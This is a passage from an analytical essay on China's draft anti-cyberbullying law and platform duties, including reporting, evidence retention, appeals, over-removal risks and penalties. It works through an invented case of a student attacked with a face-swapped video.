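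Li Bencan likewise argues that criminal law should concentrate on those who start, organise or incite the abuse. Li would still hold ordinary participants responsible, by adding up their small acts until they amount to an offence. A platform could apply the same idea to its own penalties by counting a user's insults across separate attacks, so that someone who leaves two insults in each of 20 attacks is not treated as a first-time offender each time.

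Restricting earnings is a good response to account operators who, as Xinmin Weekly reported, publish attacks to earn money from views. Closing one of their accounts may not achieve much if they have others, but they would have little reason to repeat an attack that earns nothing.

Article 16 does not specify how long blacklisting or the ban on re-registration lasts for people who organise abuse or use it for marketing.

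Article 34 extends the duties to the agencies that manage and promote online creators (multi-channel networks). If an agency discovers that one of its creators is cyberbullying, it must take steps such as warning the creator, suspending their earnings, ending the contract or telling the platform. If the agency itself took part in or encouraged the abuse, the platform must act against both the agency and the creators' accounts, and report to the provincial internet regulator. Acting against the agency is useful when it runs dozens of accounts and could easily replace a closed one.

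Article 20 requires platforms to lower the credit rating of accounts involved in cyberbullying and adjust their services accordingly. For example, a platform might bar a low-rated account from livestreaming. In *反网络暴力法征集意见收官*, Li Cong of Beijing News (2026) reports that Zhu Wei, an associate professor at China University of Political Science and Law, wants each account's rating tied to a lasting record of participation in cyberbullying. Zhu also wants each person to have only one real-name account. That would make a low rating harder to evade, but a wrong rating much more damaging. Article 20 contains no rule on how someone can recover a good rating.

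### Notices, complaints and corrections

Article 18 gives users who suffer cyberbullying the right to ask a platform to delete, block or unlink the material. The platform must act "promptly" (及时), with no fixed deadline. Because the article covers only users, a victim without an account may have to rely on Article 36, which lets anyone complain about a cyberbullying risk, or on the Civil Code's general rule on infringing content. A notice under the Civil Code must include preliminary evidence and the victim's real identity.

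Platforms may receive thousands of complaints about a single attack, including from people who have seen only a screenshot. Article 36 requires platforms to tell each complainant the result, but not to explain it. A short explanation would help, because a victim told only "no violation found" may not realize that the platform needs a link to the original post, and may give up instead of sending one.

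Article 19 would also require platforms to correct false or misleading cyberbullying information. Xinmin Weekly found that official corrections usually attracted little attention compared with the rumours. Zeng Chi, a researcher at Renmin University, told the magazine that some people online want a story rather than the truth, and may not bother to share a correction. Zeng recommended sending corrections to every user who had viewed the rumour, as well as displaying them on the front page. A platform that keeps viewing records can do this easily, but it should leave out the victim's name and picture to avoid spreading the story further.

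### Protecting the person under attack

Article 14 would require platforms to let users block strangers or particular people and prevent others from commenting on or reposting what they publish. These settings can stop hundreds of hostile messages from reaching someone, but they do little about abuse posted elsewhere. In the invented case, most of the 4,000 comments could be under the uploader's video, where the student's settings have no effect. Closing comments on the student's own posts would also prevent friends who wanted to help from commenting there.

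Tools of this kind date back to at least November 2022, when the authorities issued a notice on cyberbullying that included a "one-click" protection function. Xinmin Weekly called this far from enough. It reported that the wife of an internet personality known as Guanguan complained about videos that infringed her likeness. The platform deleted them, but new accounts posted more.

A more recent case shows much the same problem. In July 2026 strangers took a woman's holiday photographs, combined them with pictures of other women and added captions hinting at prostitution. The woman, whom Li Cong calls Jiang Yuan, filed dozens of reports with several platforms. The platforms rejected some reports, left others pending and sometimes hid a post without really restricting the account behind it. When a comment from one account was removed, the account's owner switched to another and continued. Jiang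 has collected evidence on 60 or 70 accounts.

This happened almost two years after the 2024 Provisions had taken effect, so the written duties alone are clearly not enough. But press reports tend to feature people whom the tools failed, because someone who stopped an attack by blocking strangers has little reason to contact a journalist. To measure the tools' effect, a platform would have to compare how much abuse similar victims received with and without them.

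Article 14 also requires a platform to warn users it discovers are at risk. If the risk may harm minors, elderly people, disabled people or similar groups, or may have serious consequences such as injury, the platform must also offer guidance and support and help them turn on the protective settings. An adult student in danger of self-harm should therefore qualify for this help. Services such as social networks and livestreaming must offer a mode for minors that lets guardians receive warnings about cyberbullying. These could bring help sooner, although some teenagers will hide the abuse because they do not want their parents to know.

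Article 36 uses a slightly different list for prioritizing complaints. It names minors and disabled people "and other groups", so elderly people have priority only if the platform includes them in the other groups. Platforms may also have trouble identifying who qualifies. The national identity service can give platforms a user's age bracket, but its rules provide nothing similar for disability. Letting complainants tick a box would be the least intrusive solution, though a few people might abuse it.

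Wang Ran suggests using social bots to post friendly messages that counter the abuse. This seems doubtful, because 200 friendly bots would make 200 hostile ones harder to spot, and a student who discovered that the support came from software might feel even more alone.

### The attack on the student, hour by hour

Suppose the face-swapped video appears to show the student stealing from a charity box. Ten minutes after the upload, a friend reports it. The platform treats it as a cyberbullying risk, stops recommending it, adds a risk label and warns the student.

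Article 16 does not yet clearly require the platform to remove the video, because it is still a single post. The student can instead send a notice under the Civil Code that the video infringes their likeness. The speed of the platform's warning matters a great deal, because a student who is asleep or in an exam cannot send a notice.

If the comments arrive at a steady rate, there are about 667 by the end of the first hour. A reviewer then looks at the whole discussion, finds concentrated insults and applies Article 16. The platform removes the video and the abusive comments, closes the comment section and suspends the accounts that appear to be run by software. If nobody moves the attack elsewhere, this prevents up to 3,333 further comments. A decision at the end of the third hour would prevent at most 2,000.

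Some attackers will move elsewhere, so during the second and third hours the platform has to look for copies, screenshots and new posts about the student. Digital fingerprints help it find copies of the video. People need to review new accusations, since attackers may now claim that the platform is protecting a thief. This is a good time for the platform to send a correction to everyone who watched the video.

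By the fourth hour the platform should also be reversing its mistakes, which may include hiding comments that defended the student or suspending classmates who wrote from the same campus network. If it waited until the attack was over, the student would go through the final hours without their support. The platform can leave decisions on blacklists, credit ratings and permanent closures until the next day, because a temporary suspension is enough to stop an account during the attack.

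If the platform refuses to act, Article 37 lets the student ask a court for an injunction. The student must have evidence of the abuse and show that the platform has failed to take the necessary measures and that delay would cause damage that is hard to repair. Xinmin Weekly noted in 2023 that injunctions take time, so a direct complaint to the platform is usually better unless the platform disputes that the content is unlawful. An injunction would come too late for a six-hour attack but could help against copies that continue to circulate.

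#### The video's maker

Once the comments begin, the platform should treat the video as part of the concentrated abuse and remove it under Article 16, because otherwise it could delete 4,000 comments and leave up the fake video that provoked them.

Someone who makes a video has not necessarily organised or incited an attack. The case for blacklisting the maker's account is strong if they posted the video with a call to "let this thief know what you think". If the maker sent it privately to a friend who then posted it, the platform should act against the friend's account first and deal with the maker separately once it has reliable evidence.

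Covering the student's face would not necessarily protect the maker. Huanqiu's *在网上辱骂他人，但没有指名道姓，是否构成侵权？* describes a case in Zaozhuang about a livestreamer with 600,000 followers. Another user set up a 90-member fan group, posted an AI-made memorial portrait of her as if she were dead, and organised others to attack her. The user argued that the posts did not name her and that the videos obscured her face. The court held that abuse can still infringe someone's reputation if the audience can tell who it is about.

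If the video were sexual, the harm could be severe even if nobody added an insult. According to Li Cong, the Qianqian law firm in Beijing proposed that the law list spreading intimate images without consent as a method of cyberbullying. Its lawyers considered putting this in the definition but decided that placing it among the prohibited methods would connect it better to the penalties. The proposal makes sense, but Article 31 forbids its listed methods only when people use them for cyberbullying, so sharing a single private image might still fall outside the law unless the legislature also changes Article 2.

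#### The automated accounts

If the evidence connects the 200 software-run accounts, it is reasonable to suspend them all at once, because the others could keep operating while the platform reviewed them one by one. A contributor to the consultation told Li Cong that automation and AI had reduced the cost of running many accounts to almost nothing. The platform therefore has to close the accounts and also prevent the operator from returning.

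However, a blacklist may penalize the wrong people. If the operator bought 150 accounts and rented 50, the identities on file belong to 200 other people. Banning them would punish those who sold or rented out their accounts but leave the operator free to buy more. The platform should block any devices and payment methods it can link to the accounts, and blacklist the operator once the authorities or its own evidence establish the operator's identity.

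#### A sincere critic

Someone who believes the video might comment, "If this is real, the university should investigate." The comment does not insult or threaten the student. It relies on a false video, but the writer does not know that and has expressed doubt. The platform should either leave the comment up or hide it with the rest of the discussion. It should also send the writer the correction and not restrict their account.

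The same person would be in a different position if they kept calling the student a thief after learning that the video was fake. A correction can therefore serve as fair warning to the many people who may have been honestly mistaken, and those who repeat the accusation after it have much less of an excuse.

#### A journalist who exposes the video

A journalist may repost part of the video to show that it is fake. Software that matches video fingerprints cannot distinguish this repost from another attack, so a person should check before the platform restricts the journalist's account. The platform chapter has no exception for news reporting.

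Other Chinese law does protect reporting. Article 1025 of the Civil Code generally exempts news reporting and public criticism in the public interest from liability for harming someone's reputation. It does not protect people who invent facts, fail to check seriously false material or use insulting language. *网络暴力刑法规制的路径选择及反思* (2024) argues that exercising a right in the public interest can also rule out a criminal offence. A report that exposes the fake should therefore not count as cyberbullying under Article 2 of the draft, which requires an infringement of lawful rights.

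But the student may still suffer each time another viewer sees the footage. Deleting the whole report would also remove the evidence that clears the student, so the platform could keep the report up and ask the journalist to blur the face, use a single still or describe the video in words.

### Reasons and appeals

Article 22 requires a platform that restricts or suspends an account over cyberbullying to give the reason and explain how to seek redress. The account holder can appeal to the same company, which must investigate promptly. The article sets no deadline, so a three-day suspension could expire before anyone reads the appeal. It also does not require that a different employee decide the appeal, and it provides for no outside reviewer.

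Article 22 mentions measures against accounts but not the deletion of a post, a limit on its reach or a risk label. The Civil Code partly fills this gap when a platform has removed a post in response to a complaint. The author can send a statement, with preliminary evidence, that the post infringes no rights. If the complainant does not then go to the authorities or to court within a reasonable time, the platform must restore the post. This does not help when a platform deletes a post on its own initiative, and authors may never find out that a platform has limited a post's reach. Authors therefore have the least protection against the measures that platforms can take on the weakest evidence. The legislature should extend Article 22 to posts and require platforms to tell authors when they have limited a post's reach, at least once an attack is over and this information can no longer help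 the attackers.

Wang Ran similarly calls for "technological due process." In *网络平台信息内容规制结构的公法反思*, Kong Xiangwen explains that the state gives platforms the task of controlling unlawful content, but the rules that bind public authorities do not apply to platforms' decisions because these look like private dealings between a company and its customers. Kong proposes clearer limits on what platforms must review and an explicit duty for them to protect users' fundamental rights.

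Figures on successful appeals would be useful but easy to misread. Suppose a platform restricts 1,000 accounts, 100 of them by mistake. Fifty users appeal, 20 of whom were wrongly restricted, and the platform restores 15 of those 20 accounts. The success rate is 30 per cent, but 85 users remain wrongly restricted, 80 of whom never appealed. An annual report under Article 21 should therefore include an independent check of a random sample of restrictions, along with the number of appeals and their results.

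### Whether platforms will remove lawful criticism

The main objection to these duties is that platforms will delete too much. The definition is vague, and platforms face much heavier consequences for failing to control abuse than for wrongly restricting an account. According to CMS, a platform that fails to control abuse could be fined up to 10 million yuan in the worst cases. If it wrongly restricts an account, Article 22 requires only that it lift the restriction after a successful appeal.

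Suppose leaving up an abusive post costs a platform 50 times as much, on average, as deleting a lawful one. The platform then saves money by deleting any post with more than about a 2 per cent chance of being abusive. Most posts it deleted near that threshold would be lawful. A platform that expected to lose users or pay compensation for wrongful deletions would set a higher threshold.

Some of the wording makes this worse. Yin told An that "inciting hatred" and "stirring up antagonism" (挑动对立) are relatively abstract, and that later rules or a judicial interpretation should separate ordinary opinions from inflammatory attacks. For example, a post accusing a factory of cheating migrant workers might stir up antagonism between workers and managers but also be true and important. Kong warned that unclear legal standards, combined with stricter regulation of platforms, could have a chilling effect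 on speech. Human Rights Watch similarly criticised vague offences such as "disrupting online order" in the separate cybercrime bill.

One user's experience suggests what over-removal looks like in practice and shows that attackers can use the complaint system against a critic. Wang Zhihao, a pet blogger, began posting against animal cruelty in early 2025 and sometimes faced mass reporting. He told Li Cong that platforms often responded by limiting posts, taking them down or even banning accounts, while failing to deal properly with material he had reported as animal abuse. He now posts much less and expresses his views cautiously. Wang welcomes the draft's clearer definition but fears that platforms under pressure to comply will apply crude rules to everyone. This is only his side of the story, and one case cannot show how common wrongful removal is.

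#### Companies and officials

Including organisations increases the danger. An says scholars disagreed over whether to include them. Yin supports including them because attacks on companies and social organisations can cause serious economic and social damage, but thinks the implementing rules should treat organisations somewhat differently from individuals.

Suppose 300 people post within one evening that a restaurant chain's food made them ill. The posts are concentrated and damage the chain's reputation. If they are true, they should not infringe its rights, but the platform cannot inspect the restaurants to find out. The chain can send a professionally drafted notice under Article 18, while most customers have only a photo of their meal as evidence. The platform may think it safer to delete the posts, even though other customers need the warning.

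An organisation should have to meet a higher standard than a student to get posts about it removed. An organisation feels no fear or humiliation, and a large company can publish a reply that many people will see. The law could require organisations to identify specific false statements before a platform removes criticism of them. This requirement would not apply to threats against their staff or to posts that publish staff members' personal data.

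A more serious concern is that officials could use the law against their critics. Officials can invoke it as individuals, and nothing in Article 2 excludes government bodies from the organisations it protects. When the authorities consulted on criminal guidance about cyberbullying in 2023, the lawyer Lyu Fangzhi warned that it would mainly affect citizens who criticised officials unless something restrained official power. According to the research firm China Policy, Lyu said this had already happened with a 2013 judicial interpretation on online defamation. That is one lawyer's assessment, but platforms have the same incentive to remove criticism here, since they have little to gain from a dispute with a local government over somebody else's post.

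#### How far the safeguards answer the objection

Defenders of the draft point to the words "concentrated or sustained". Zhi Zhenfeng told CCTV News that the draft seeks to protect both victims and normal expression, including public scrutiny. This wording protects a single harsh remark, but it offers less protection when thousands of people criticise the same official after a scandal, because their posts are concentrated. One critic's weekly posts about the same mayor could also count as sustained, and the outcome would then depend on whether the posts infringe the mayor's rights.

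The final guidance, *关于依法惩治网络暴力违法犯罪的指导意见*, provides a better reply. The Supreme People's Court, the Supreme People's Procuratorate and the Ministry of Public Security (2023) issued it that September. Point 10 protects people who report crimes or misconduct online from liability for defamation unless they deliberately invent facts or spread claims they know to be false. It also keeps the draft guidance's protection for biased or heated criticism that stops short of wanton abuse. Li Huaisheng, who heads an institute of internet law at China University of Political Science and Law, drew a similar line when discussing the draft with CCTV News.

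This distinction would help both the sincere critic and the restaurant chain's customers, who might be angry or mistaken without having invented anything. But the guidance is for courts, prosecutors and police deciding when to treat speech as an offence, and it does not forbid platforms to delete other speech. It also describes cyberbullying as abuse of individuals, so its drafters had little reason to consider how companies might use the rules against customers.

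The legislature could solve much of this by putting the guidance's protection for criticism and whistleblowing into Article 2 and applying it to organisations as well. Platforms would then have a legal reason to refuse when a company or an official demands a deletion. Lyu's objection would remain, because it concerns how officials use their power more than how the law is worded.

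## Keeping records and reporting to the authorities

Under the draft, a platform that slows or removes abusive material must often also report it to the authorities, sometimes when there is only a risk of abuse. Under Article 49 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a network operator that discovers information the law forbids people to publish must already stop transmitting it, keep records and report it. Article 16 of the draft applies much the same rule to cyberbullying information, but the draft's requirement to report risks goes further than Article 49.

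### When a platform must report

The CAC's text contains seven reporting triggers.

| What has happened | Article | Whom the platform must tell | How fast | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a cyberbullying risk, and views, searches, comments or complaints rise markedly | 13, paragraph 2 | "Relevant departments" | Promptly | How large the rise must be, and over what period |
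| There is a risk that someone is using AI for cyberbullying | 13, paragraph 3 | "Relevant departments" | No time given | How strong the signs of AI must be |
| A risk may harm minors, elderly people, disabled people or similar users, or may have serious consequences such as injury or loss of property | 14 | The internet regulator, the police and other departments | No time given | How likely the harm must be, and how the platform knows who is vulnerable |
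| There are signs of a cyberbullying crime | 14 | The police | Promptly | Whether this includes offences that normally only the victim can prosecute |
| The platform finds cyberbullying information | 16 | The internet regulator and other departments | It must stop transmission immediately; no separate time for the report | Whether one report can cover a whole attack |
| That information is false or misleading | 19 | "Relevant competent departments" | It must act against the rumour promptly; no separate time for the report | How sure the platform must be that the information is false |
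| An agency for online creators carried out or encouraged cyberbullying | 34 | The provincial internet regulator | No time given | Whether the agency's or the platform's location decides the province |

The chapter on platforms (Articles 11 to 22) sets no deadline in hours, no numerical threshold and no retention period. The word "promptly" applies to the report itself in only two of the seven cases.

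The draft also doesn't make clear which departments are the "relevant departments". Article 6 gives a role to the CAC, the police and the departments for education, telecommunications, civil affairs, culture, health and broadcasting, all of which have local counterparts. A platform based in Hangzhou might handle a case with a victim in Chengdu and attackers in 30 other cities. With a single national channel, the platform would not have to guess which office to contact, and Article 38 already directs departments to share information about cases with the police and courts.

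A percentage alone would be a poor test of a marked rise in attention. An increase from two comments an hour to 20 is tenfold but may only mean that two friends are arguing. For a film star, an increase from 50,000 to 60,000 is only 20 per cent but adds 10,000 comments. A platform could require both a relative and an absolute rise, such as five times the person's usual number of comments and at least 100 within an hour. At 11 comments a minute, the attack on the student in the invented example would reach the 100-comment threshold after about nine minutes.

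Article 14 would require platforms to report signs of a crime to the police, but not to ask the victim first. It does not exclude insult and defamation, which are crimes in China that normally only the victim can prosecute, unless the offence seriously endangers public order or national interests. Someone whose intimate pictures are circulating may not want local officers to see them. The legislature should let an adult victim decide whether the platform reports the offence, except where someone's life or safety is in danger.

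One attack can easily trigger several reporting requirements. The student's case would involve a risk of AI-enabled abuse, a sharp rise in comments, the discovery of cyberbullying information and a false accusation of theft, all within about an hour. If the student were in danger of self-harm, Article 14 would require another report. Filing five separate reports would take time staff need to stop the attack, so the platform should be able to open one case and update it.

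### Every alert or only confirmed cases

A cautious company might report everything its software flags. In the worked example of a platform with 10 million items a day, the classifier flags 108,900 items, of which 99,900 are innocent. The platform could instead report only what remains after its checks on targets and accounts, or wait for a reviewer and send one report per attack. The last row of the table assumes an average of 100 abusive items per attack.

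| What the platform reports | Reports a day | Innocent items reported | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every alert from the classifier | 108,900 | 99,900 | Officials overlook urgent cases and receive data on people who did nothing wrong |
| Every item left after the automatic checks | 9,099 | 999 | One report in nine is wrong |
| Every attack that a reviewer has confirmed | 81 | Few, if reviewers are careful | The report comes too late to help during a fast attack |

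Reporting every alert would produce almost 40 million reports a year from one platform. If officials spent 30 seconds on each, they would need over 900 hours a day. The platform would technically comply, but a report about a suicidal teenager could wait behind thousands about football arguments.

Automatic reporting would also expose many people to official attention for very minor conduct. Discussing the 2023 draft guidance on punishing online abuse, Xinmin Weekly argued that the authorities should be more tolerant of the many comments in the grey area and of people who merely follow the crowd. Automatic reporting would send the authorities those comments. Under Article 40 of the draft, the police may issue a written warning, stating the person's identity and the facts, to someone whose cyberbullying does not lead to a public-order penalty. Human Rights Watch notes that under the separate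 cybercrime bill, the police and other authorities could record violations of that bill in offenders' credit files.

Waiting for confirmation protects users better, but a platform that always waited would violate the draft law, because Articles 13 and 14 require some reports at the risk stage. Waiting could also be dangerous. If the student has written about wanting to die, the police need to know where the student is now, even if a reviewer has not yet decided whether the comments are concentrated.

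The platform could solve most of this by varying what it reports. Where someone's life is in danger, it would contact the police at once and give them the information they need to find the person. For other risks, its first report could describe the material, its reach and any signs that it was made with AI, without naming any user. It would send names only if a reviewer confirmed the abuse and the authorities needed them. The reporting provisions do not specify what a report must contain, so they leave room for this approach, although officials could still ask for more.

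The police would need a matching duty to respond to a platform's warning. Article 26 requires them to go out promptly when a victim reports being in physical danger because of cyberbullying, but it does not mention warnings from platforms. If the victim has stopped answering the phone, the platform's warning may be the only one the police receive.

### What a platform must save

Deleting abuse can destroy evidence the victim needs in court. Article 17 therefore requires platforms that discover or deal with cyberbullying information, or the accounts behind it, to promptly save the content and data such as the numbers of views, comments and reposts. Article 16 also requires them to keep "relevant records", which probably include what the platform did, since the phrase directly follows the list of measures against content and accounts. Article 19 requires a record when the platform corrects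 false information.

These duties begin too late to preserve all the important evidence. Ten minutes after the upload, the video of the student is still only a risk, so Article 17 does not clearly require the platform to save it. If the uploader deleted it then, the most important evidence might be gone before a reviewer opened the case. A careful platform would save a copy as soon as it noticed the risk and delete it later if no attack followed.

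View and repost counts can decide whether an act is a crime. Under the 2013 judicial interpretation on online defamation, a defamatory item is considered serious if it has had at least 5,000 actual views or 500 reposts. Suppose a post shows 5,400 views, 900 of which came from accounts run by software. A court could reasonably exclude those, and the remaining 4,500 would be below the threshold. The platform should therefore save where the views came from as well as the total.

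A platform should also save data that shows connections between accounts. Xinmin Weekly reported that the lawyer in Liu Xuezhou's case found many accounts behind a single IP address, which a victim's screenshots would not show. Article 17 does not list IP addresses or device data, though its list is open-ended.

#### Evidence tools for victims

Platforms must also give users a prominently placed tool for collecting evidence quickly. USITO (2026), which represents US technology companies in China, lists evidence preservation among the more specific obligations the draft would impose. The tool is mainly meant to address the high cost of gathering evidence. An reports that Zhou Jiahai of the Supreme People's Court has named this cost as one of the main features of cyberbullying cases. The law professor Yin Bo told An that the tool would help victims secure evidence in time.

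The draft does not describe the tool. At its simplest, it could be a button that saves a post with its time, link and account number. That would help the student little, because she or he would have to press it 4,000 times and read every insult again. A better version would let the student export the full record without reading it, including comments the platform had already removed. The file should identify accounts only by number and leave it to the court or the police to obtain the owners' names. Otherwise, someone could provoke a few insults to find out who a critic is.

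### A record that would stand up in court

A judge needs to know that the saved material is complete and unaltered. A cryptographic hash of each file would reveal a later change, but a dishonest employee could change a file and then calculate a new hash. The platform can prevent this by immediately sending the hash to an outside timestamp service, which proves that the file existed by that time.

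Chinese courts already accept evidence of this kind. Under the Supreme People's Court's rules on civil evidence, courts generally presume that electronic data is authentic if a neutral third party recorded and stored it and then supplies or confirms it. A platform might count as neutral when the student sues the person who posted the video. The platform would be hard to call neutral if the student also sued it for reacting too slowly, so the outside timestamp matters most in that case.

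Below is what the main record might contain by the end of the day. All the details are invented.

| Entry | Student's case | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Face-swapped video, 19 seconds, original file saved at 14:10:25 | Preserves the video if the uploader deletes it |
| File hash | 7c1e…b904, sent to an outside timestamp service at 14:10:31 | Shows whether anyone has changed the file since |
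| Upload | 14:00:07, account A-1, "no label needed" selected | Connects the video to an account and records a false declaration |
| First warning | A friend's complaint at 14:10:22 | Shows when the platform knew of the risk |
| Software result | Face-swap detector, version 4.2, score 0.91, threshold 0.80 | Lets an expert repeat the test |
| Reach at 15:00 | 21,300 views, 310 reposts, 667 abusive comments, with a breakdown by type of account | Shows the scale and separates people from software |
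| Linked accounts | 150 accounts on five IP addresses, with the times of their posts | Supports the finding that one operator controlled them |
| Reviewer's decision | Reviewer R-27, 15:04: concentrated insults under Article 2, with reasons | Shows that a person judged the whole case |
| Action | 15:06: video and comments removed, comment section closed, 150 accounts suspended | Shows how quickly and how strictly the platform acted |
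| Tracing | First uploader on this platform identified, generation service unknown | Separates what the platform knows from what it suspects |
| Reports | AI-related risk at 14:25, found content at 15:10 | Proves compliance with Articles 13 and 16 |
| Corrections | One classmate's account restored at 17:40 | Prevents an old mistake from counting against the classmate |

The detector's version number matters because companies update their models often. If the platform replaced version 4.2 a month later, the new version might score the same video 0.75 and not flag it. Without the old version, nobody could check whether the original decision was reasonable, so the platform would also have to archive the model or at least keep its test results.

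A record like this can also be used against the platform. In the example, almost 54 minutes pass between the first warning and the reviewer's decision, and the student's lawyer will ask why. Companies therefore have a reason to record as little as they can, which is a good argument for listing the required entries in the law or in a standard.

### How long to keep it

Since the platform chapter sets no retention period, platforms would have to look to other rules.

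| Existing rule | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 23 | At least six months | Network logs |
| Labelling Measures, Article 9 | At least six months | Logs on AI-generated content supplied without an explicit label |
| E-Commerce Law, Article 31 | At least three years after a transaction | Information on goods, services and transactions |
| Civil Code, Article 188 | Three years | The general time limit for bringing a civil claim |
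| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 19 | The shortest time necessary for the purpose | Personal information, unless another law or administrative regulation sets a period |

Six months is probably too short a time to keep logs in confirmed cases. A student who spends eight months recovering and looking for a lawyer would still be well within the time limit for a civil claim, but the platform might have deleted the logs by then. Private prosecutions for insult or defamation can come even later, because the limitation period for these crimes is five years.

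Keeping everything for five years would create another danger. The file on the student contains the fake video and every insult, so a leak would spread them again. Most of the other files might concern people who did nothing wrong. If the platform kept every false alarm from the classifier for six months, it would hold about 18 million records at any time. A 30-day limit would reduce that to about 3 million.

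How long a platform keeps records should therefore depend on whether it confirms the abuse. It could delete records of false alarms after 30 days, keep those of confirmed cases for three years and extend that period if someone starts legal proceedings. It should store the records of confirmed cases separately from its ordinary data, encrypt them and log each time an employee opens one. It should not use them for advertising or to train unrelated models.

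法治日报 reports that Article 24 of the draft directs data protection authorities to make platforms give priority protection to social, medical and location information that people could use for cyberbullying. It would make sense to protect the evidence files in the same way, since they may contain all three.

### Inspections and access by the state

Article 25 lets the internet regulator, together with the police and the culture and broadcasting departments, inspect how platforms carry out their duties. Platforms must promptly give these departments the necessary help when they inspect or collect evidence. The article does not specify who decides what help is necessary, whether officials must put a request in writing, or whether the user must be told.

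The authorities already have much of this power. According to CSET's translation of the Cybersecurity Law, operators must cooperate with lawful inspections and give technical support to the police and state security agencies when they investigate crimes or protect national security. But the draft would make more information available to them, because platforms would keep records of who took part in an attack, how their accounts were connected and how the software rated each comment.

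Commentators disagree more about whether this is justified than about whether it increases state access. Stan writes that duties to log, trace and blacklist users give the authorities "a fuller map of who is saying what". Kenneth Zhou argues that Article 25, combined with Article 54, gives platforms a strong incentive to hand over user data. Article 54 can make a platform share liability for abuse it should have known about. Zhou adds that US companies could be caught between a Chinese request and American limits on disclosure.

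Officially, the law is meant to protect the rights of individuals and organisations, as well as national security and the public interest. Zhu Wei told Du that the draft is mainly about individual rights and moves the focus from punishment to prevention. Access to data can help protect those rights. If a victim cannot gather the evidence for a private prosecution, Article 41 requires the court to ask the police for help, and the police can do little unless the platform gives them its records.

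This is a good reason for access in a particular case, after a victim has complained or a court has asked, but a much weaker reason for constantly sending the authorities the names of people who might be about to join an attack. Prevention depends mostly on what the platform does in the first hour, and the platform can stop recommending a video without disclosing who commented on it.

Existing law only partly limits what officials may do with the data. Article 47 of the Cybersecurity Law requires them to keep personal information secret. Article 32 allows internet regulators to use what they obtain through cybersecurity work only to protect cybersecurity, but it is doubtful whether a report about insults counts as cybersecurity work. Neither these articles nor the draft's chapter on government set a date by which officials must delete a report that proves unfounded. The legislature could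 add such a date and make departments record the reason for each request without reducing protection for victims.

### What large platforms must add

Article 21 places extra duties on platforms with a huge number of users or a significant influence on them, but it sets no user threshold. Other Chinese rules set very different thresholds. According to Kenneth Zhou, the data security regulation in force since January 2025 defines large platforms as those with at least 50 million registered or 10 million monthly users. Rules on companion chatbots require a security assessment from services with as few as 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users.

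The figures in the data security regulation seem to fit general social networks better, but Article 21 does not refer to them. Its second test could also cover much smaller services. A forum with 40,000 accounts might have a significant influence on its users if nearly everyone at one university belonged to it.

The draft applies the duties in Articles 11 to 20 and Article 22 to every platform, so a hobby forum with two volunteer moderators would need an early-warning model and an evidence tool. Wang Ran would place the duty to control cyberbullying only on large and very large platforms. Yin told An that compliance costs would rise in the short term but that platforms would later face less reputational damage and fewer lawsuits. That may be true of Douyin, but a hobby forum might close its comment section.

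#### Rapid response and risk assessment

The draft requires large platforms to have a rapid-response mechanism but does not describe it. In the student's case, every hour of delay allows another 667 comments, so a team that starts work at nine the next morning would be too late to help. The platform needs staff on duty at all hours who can stop recommendations without waiting for a manager's approval, and a contact whom the police and victims can reach.

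Attacks also move between platforms, and Yin acknowledged to An that coordinating across them is difficult. The platform chapter does not require companies to warn each other. Large platforms could share the digital fingerprint of a face-swapped video within minutes, which would help others find copies without revealing anything about users.

Large platforms must also assess the risk of cyberbullying "regularly", but the draft sets no interval or method and does not require them to publish the results. A useful assessment would examine the platform's own products. It could measure how often the recommendation system spreads a humiliating video before anyone complains, or test whether a face-swapping effect in the app accepts a stranger's photograph. The platform could also stage an attack on a test account and time its response.

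#### Annual reports and the figures published so far

Stan's summary mentions regular reports on platforms' interventions, but the only periodic report in the platform chapter is the annual one that large platforms must publish.

The cyberbullying figures published so far mostly cover what platforms have done. After a campaign in 2022, the CAC announced that major platforms had blocked or removed over 28.75 million items related to cyberbullying. The platforms had also reminded users 1.65 million times to post politely, prompted 28,000 people to turn on protective settings and penalised 22,000 accounts.

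That is about 1,000 items for every person who received a protective prompt. The totals don't show whether the platforms stopped many small attacks before the targets needed help, or deleted a lot of abuse without telling the people it was aimed at.

An annual report should include how long the platform took to help people under attack, how many reports it made to the authorities under each article, and how many official requests for user data it received. If a company made 2 million reports to the authorities and only 1,000 led to an investigation, it would probably be reporting far too much.

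#### The European comparison

Kenneth Zhou compares Article 21 with the rules for very large online platforms in the EU's Digital Services Act. That law sets a clear threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. Platforms above it must assess their risks at least once a year, pay for an annual independent audit, publish content moderation reports every six months and give approved researchers access to data. Article 21 provides for "social supervision" of large platforms but requires neither an audit nor access for researchers, so outsiders would have little to check a company's figures against.

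The two laws differ even more on reports to the police. The EU law requires a hosting service to notify the authorities when it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A European platform would therefore have to report a credible threat to kill the student, but normally not a face-swapped video that nobody had yet commented on. The Chinese draft could require the platform to report the same video within minutes of the upload.

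## Fines, closure and liability for failure

Fines of 2 million to 10 million yuan would apply only to breaches with "particularly serious impacts or consequences", Du reports. An puts the maximum fine for other breaches at 2 million yuan. Other sanctions include warnings, confiscation of illegal gains and fines for the staff directly responsible, according to CMS.

### The ladder of penalties

| Who and what | Orders and other measures | Fine | What makes it heavier |
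|---|---|---|---|
| Platform that breaches its duties | Warning, confiscation of illegal gains | Up to 2 million yuan | Particularly serious impacts or consequences |
| Platform whose breach has such consequences | Suspension of business, closure of the site or app, loss of permit or business licence | 2 million to 10 million yuan | This is the top band |
| Staff directly responsible | None reported | Up to 1 million yuan in the most serious cases | The seriousness of the company's breach |
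| Operator of an influential account who breaks the rules for such accounts | Warning, order to correct, removal of followers, limits on functions or earnings, closure, ban on re-registering | 100,000 to 500,000 yuan, at the regulator's discretion | No higher band reported |
| Anyone who organises, incites or helps cyberbullying | Depends on the law they have broken | Depends on the law they have broken | The role itself calls for a heavier penalty |
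| Abuser who escapes a public-order penalty | Written police warning under Article 40 | None | A public-order penalty or prosecution applies instead |

Xinhua also reports that organisers would face a "heavier penalty". In Chinese law, this term (从重处罚) means a penalty towards the top of the range that already applies, not above it. According to CCTV News, people who target minors or disabled people would also face heavier penalties.

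The increase from 2 million to 10 million yuan depends on whether a breach is "particularly" serious, and it is not clear what would count. A victim's suicide probably would, but a million views of a humiliating video might not. Yin Bo told An that the draft needs clearer criteria for when a breach is serious.

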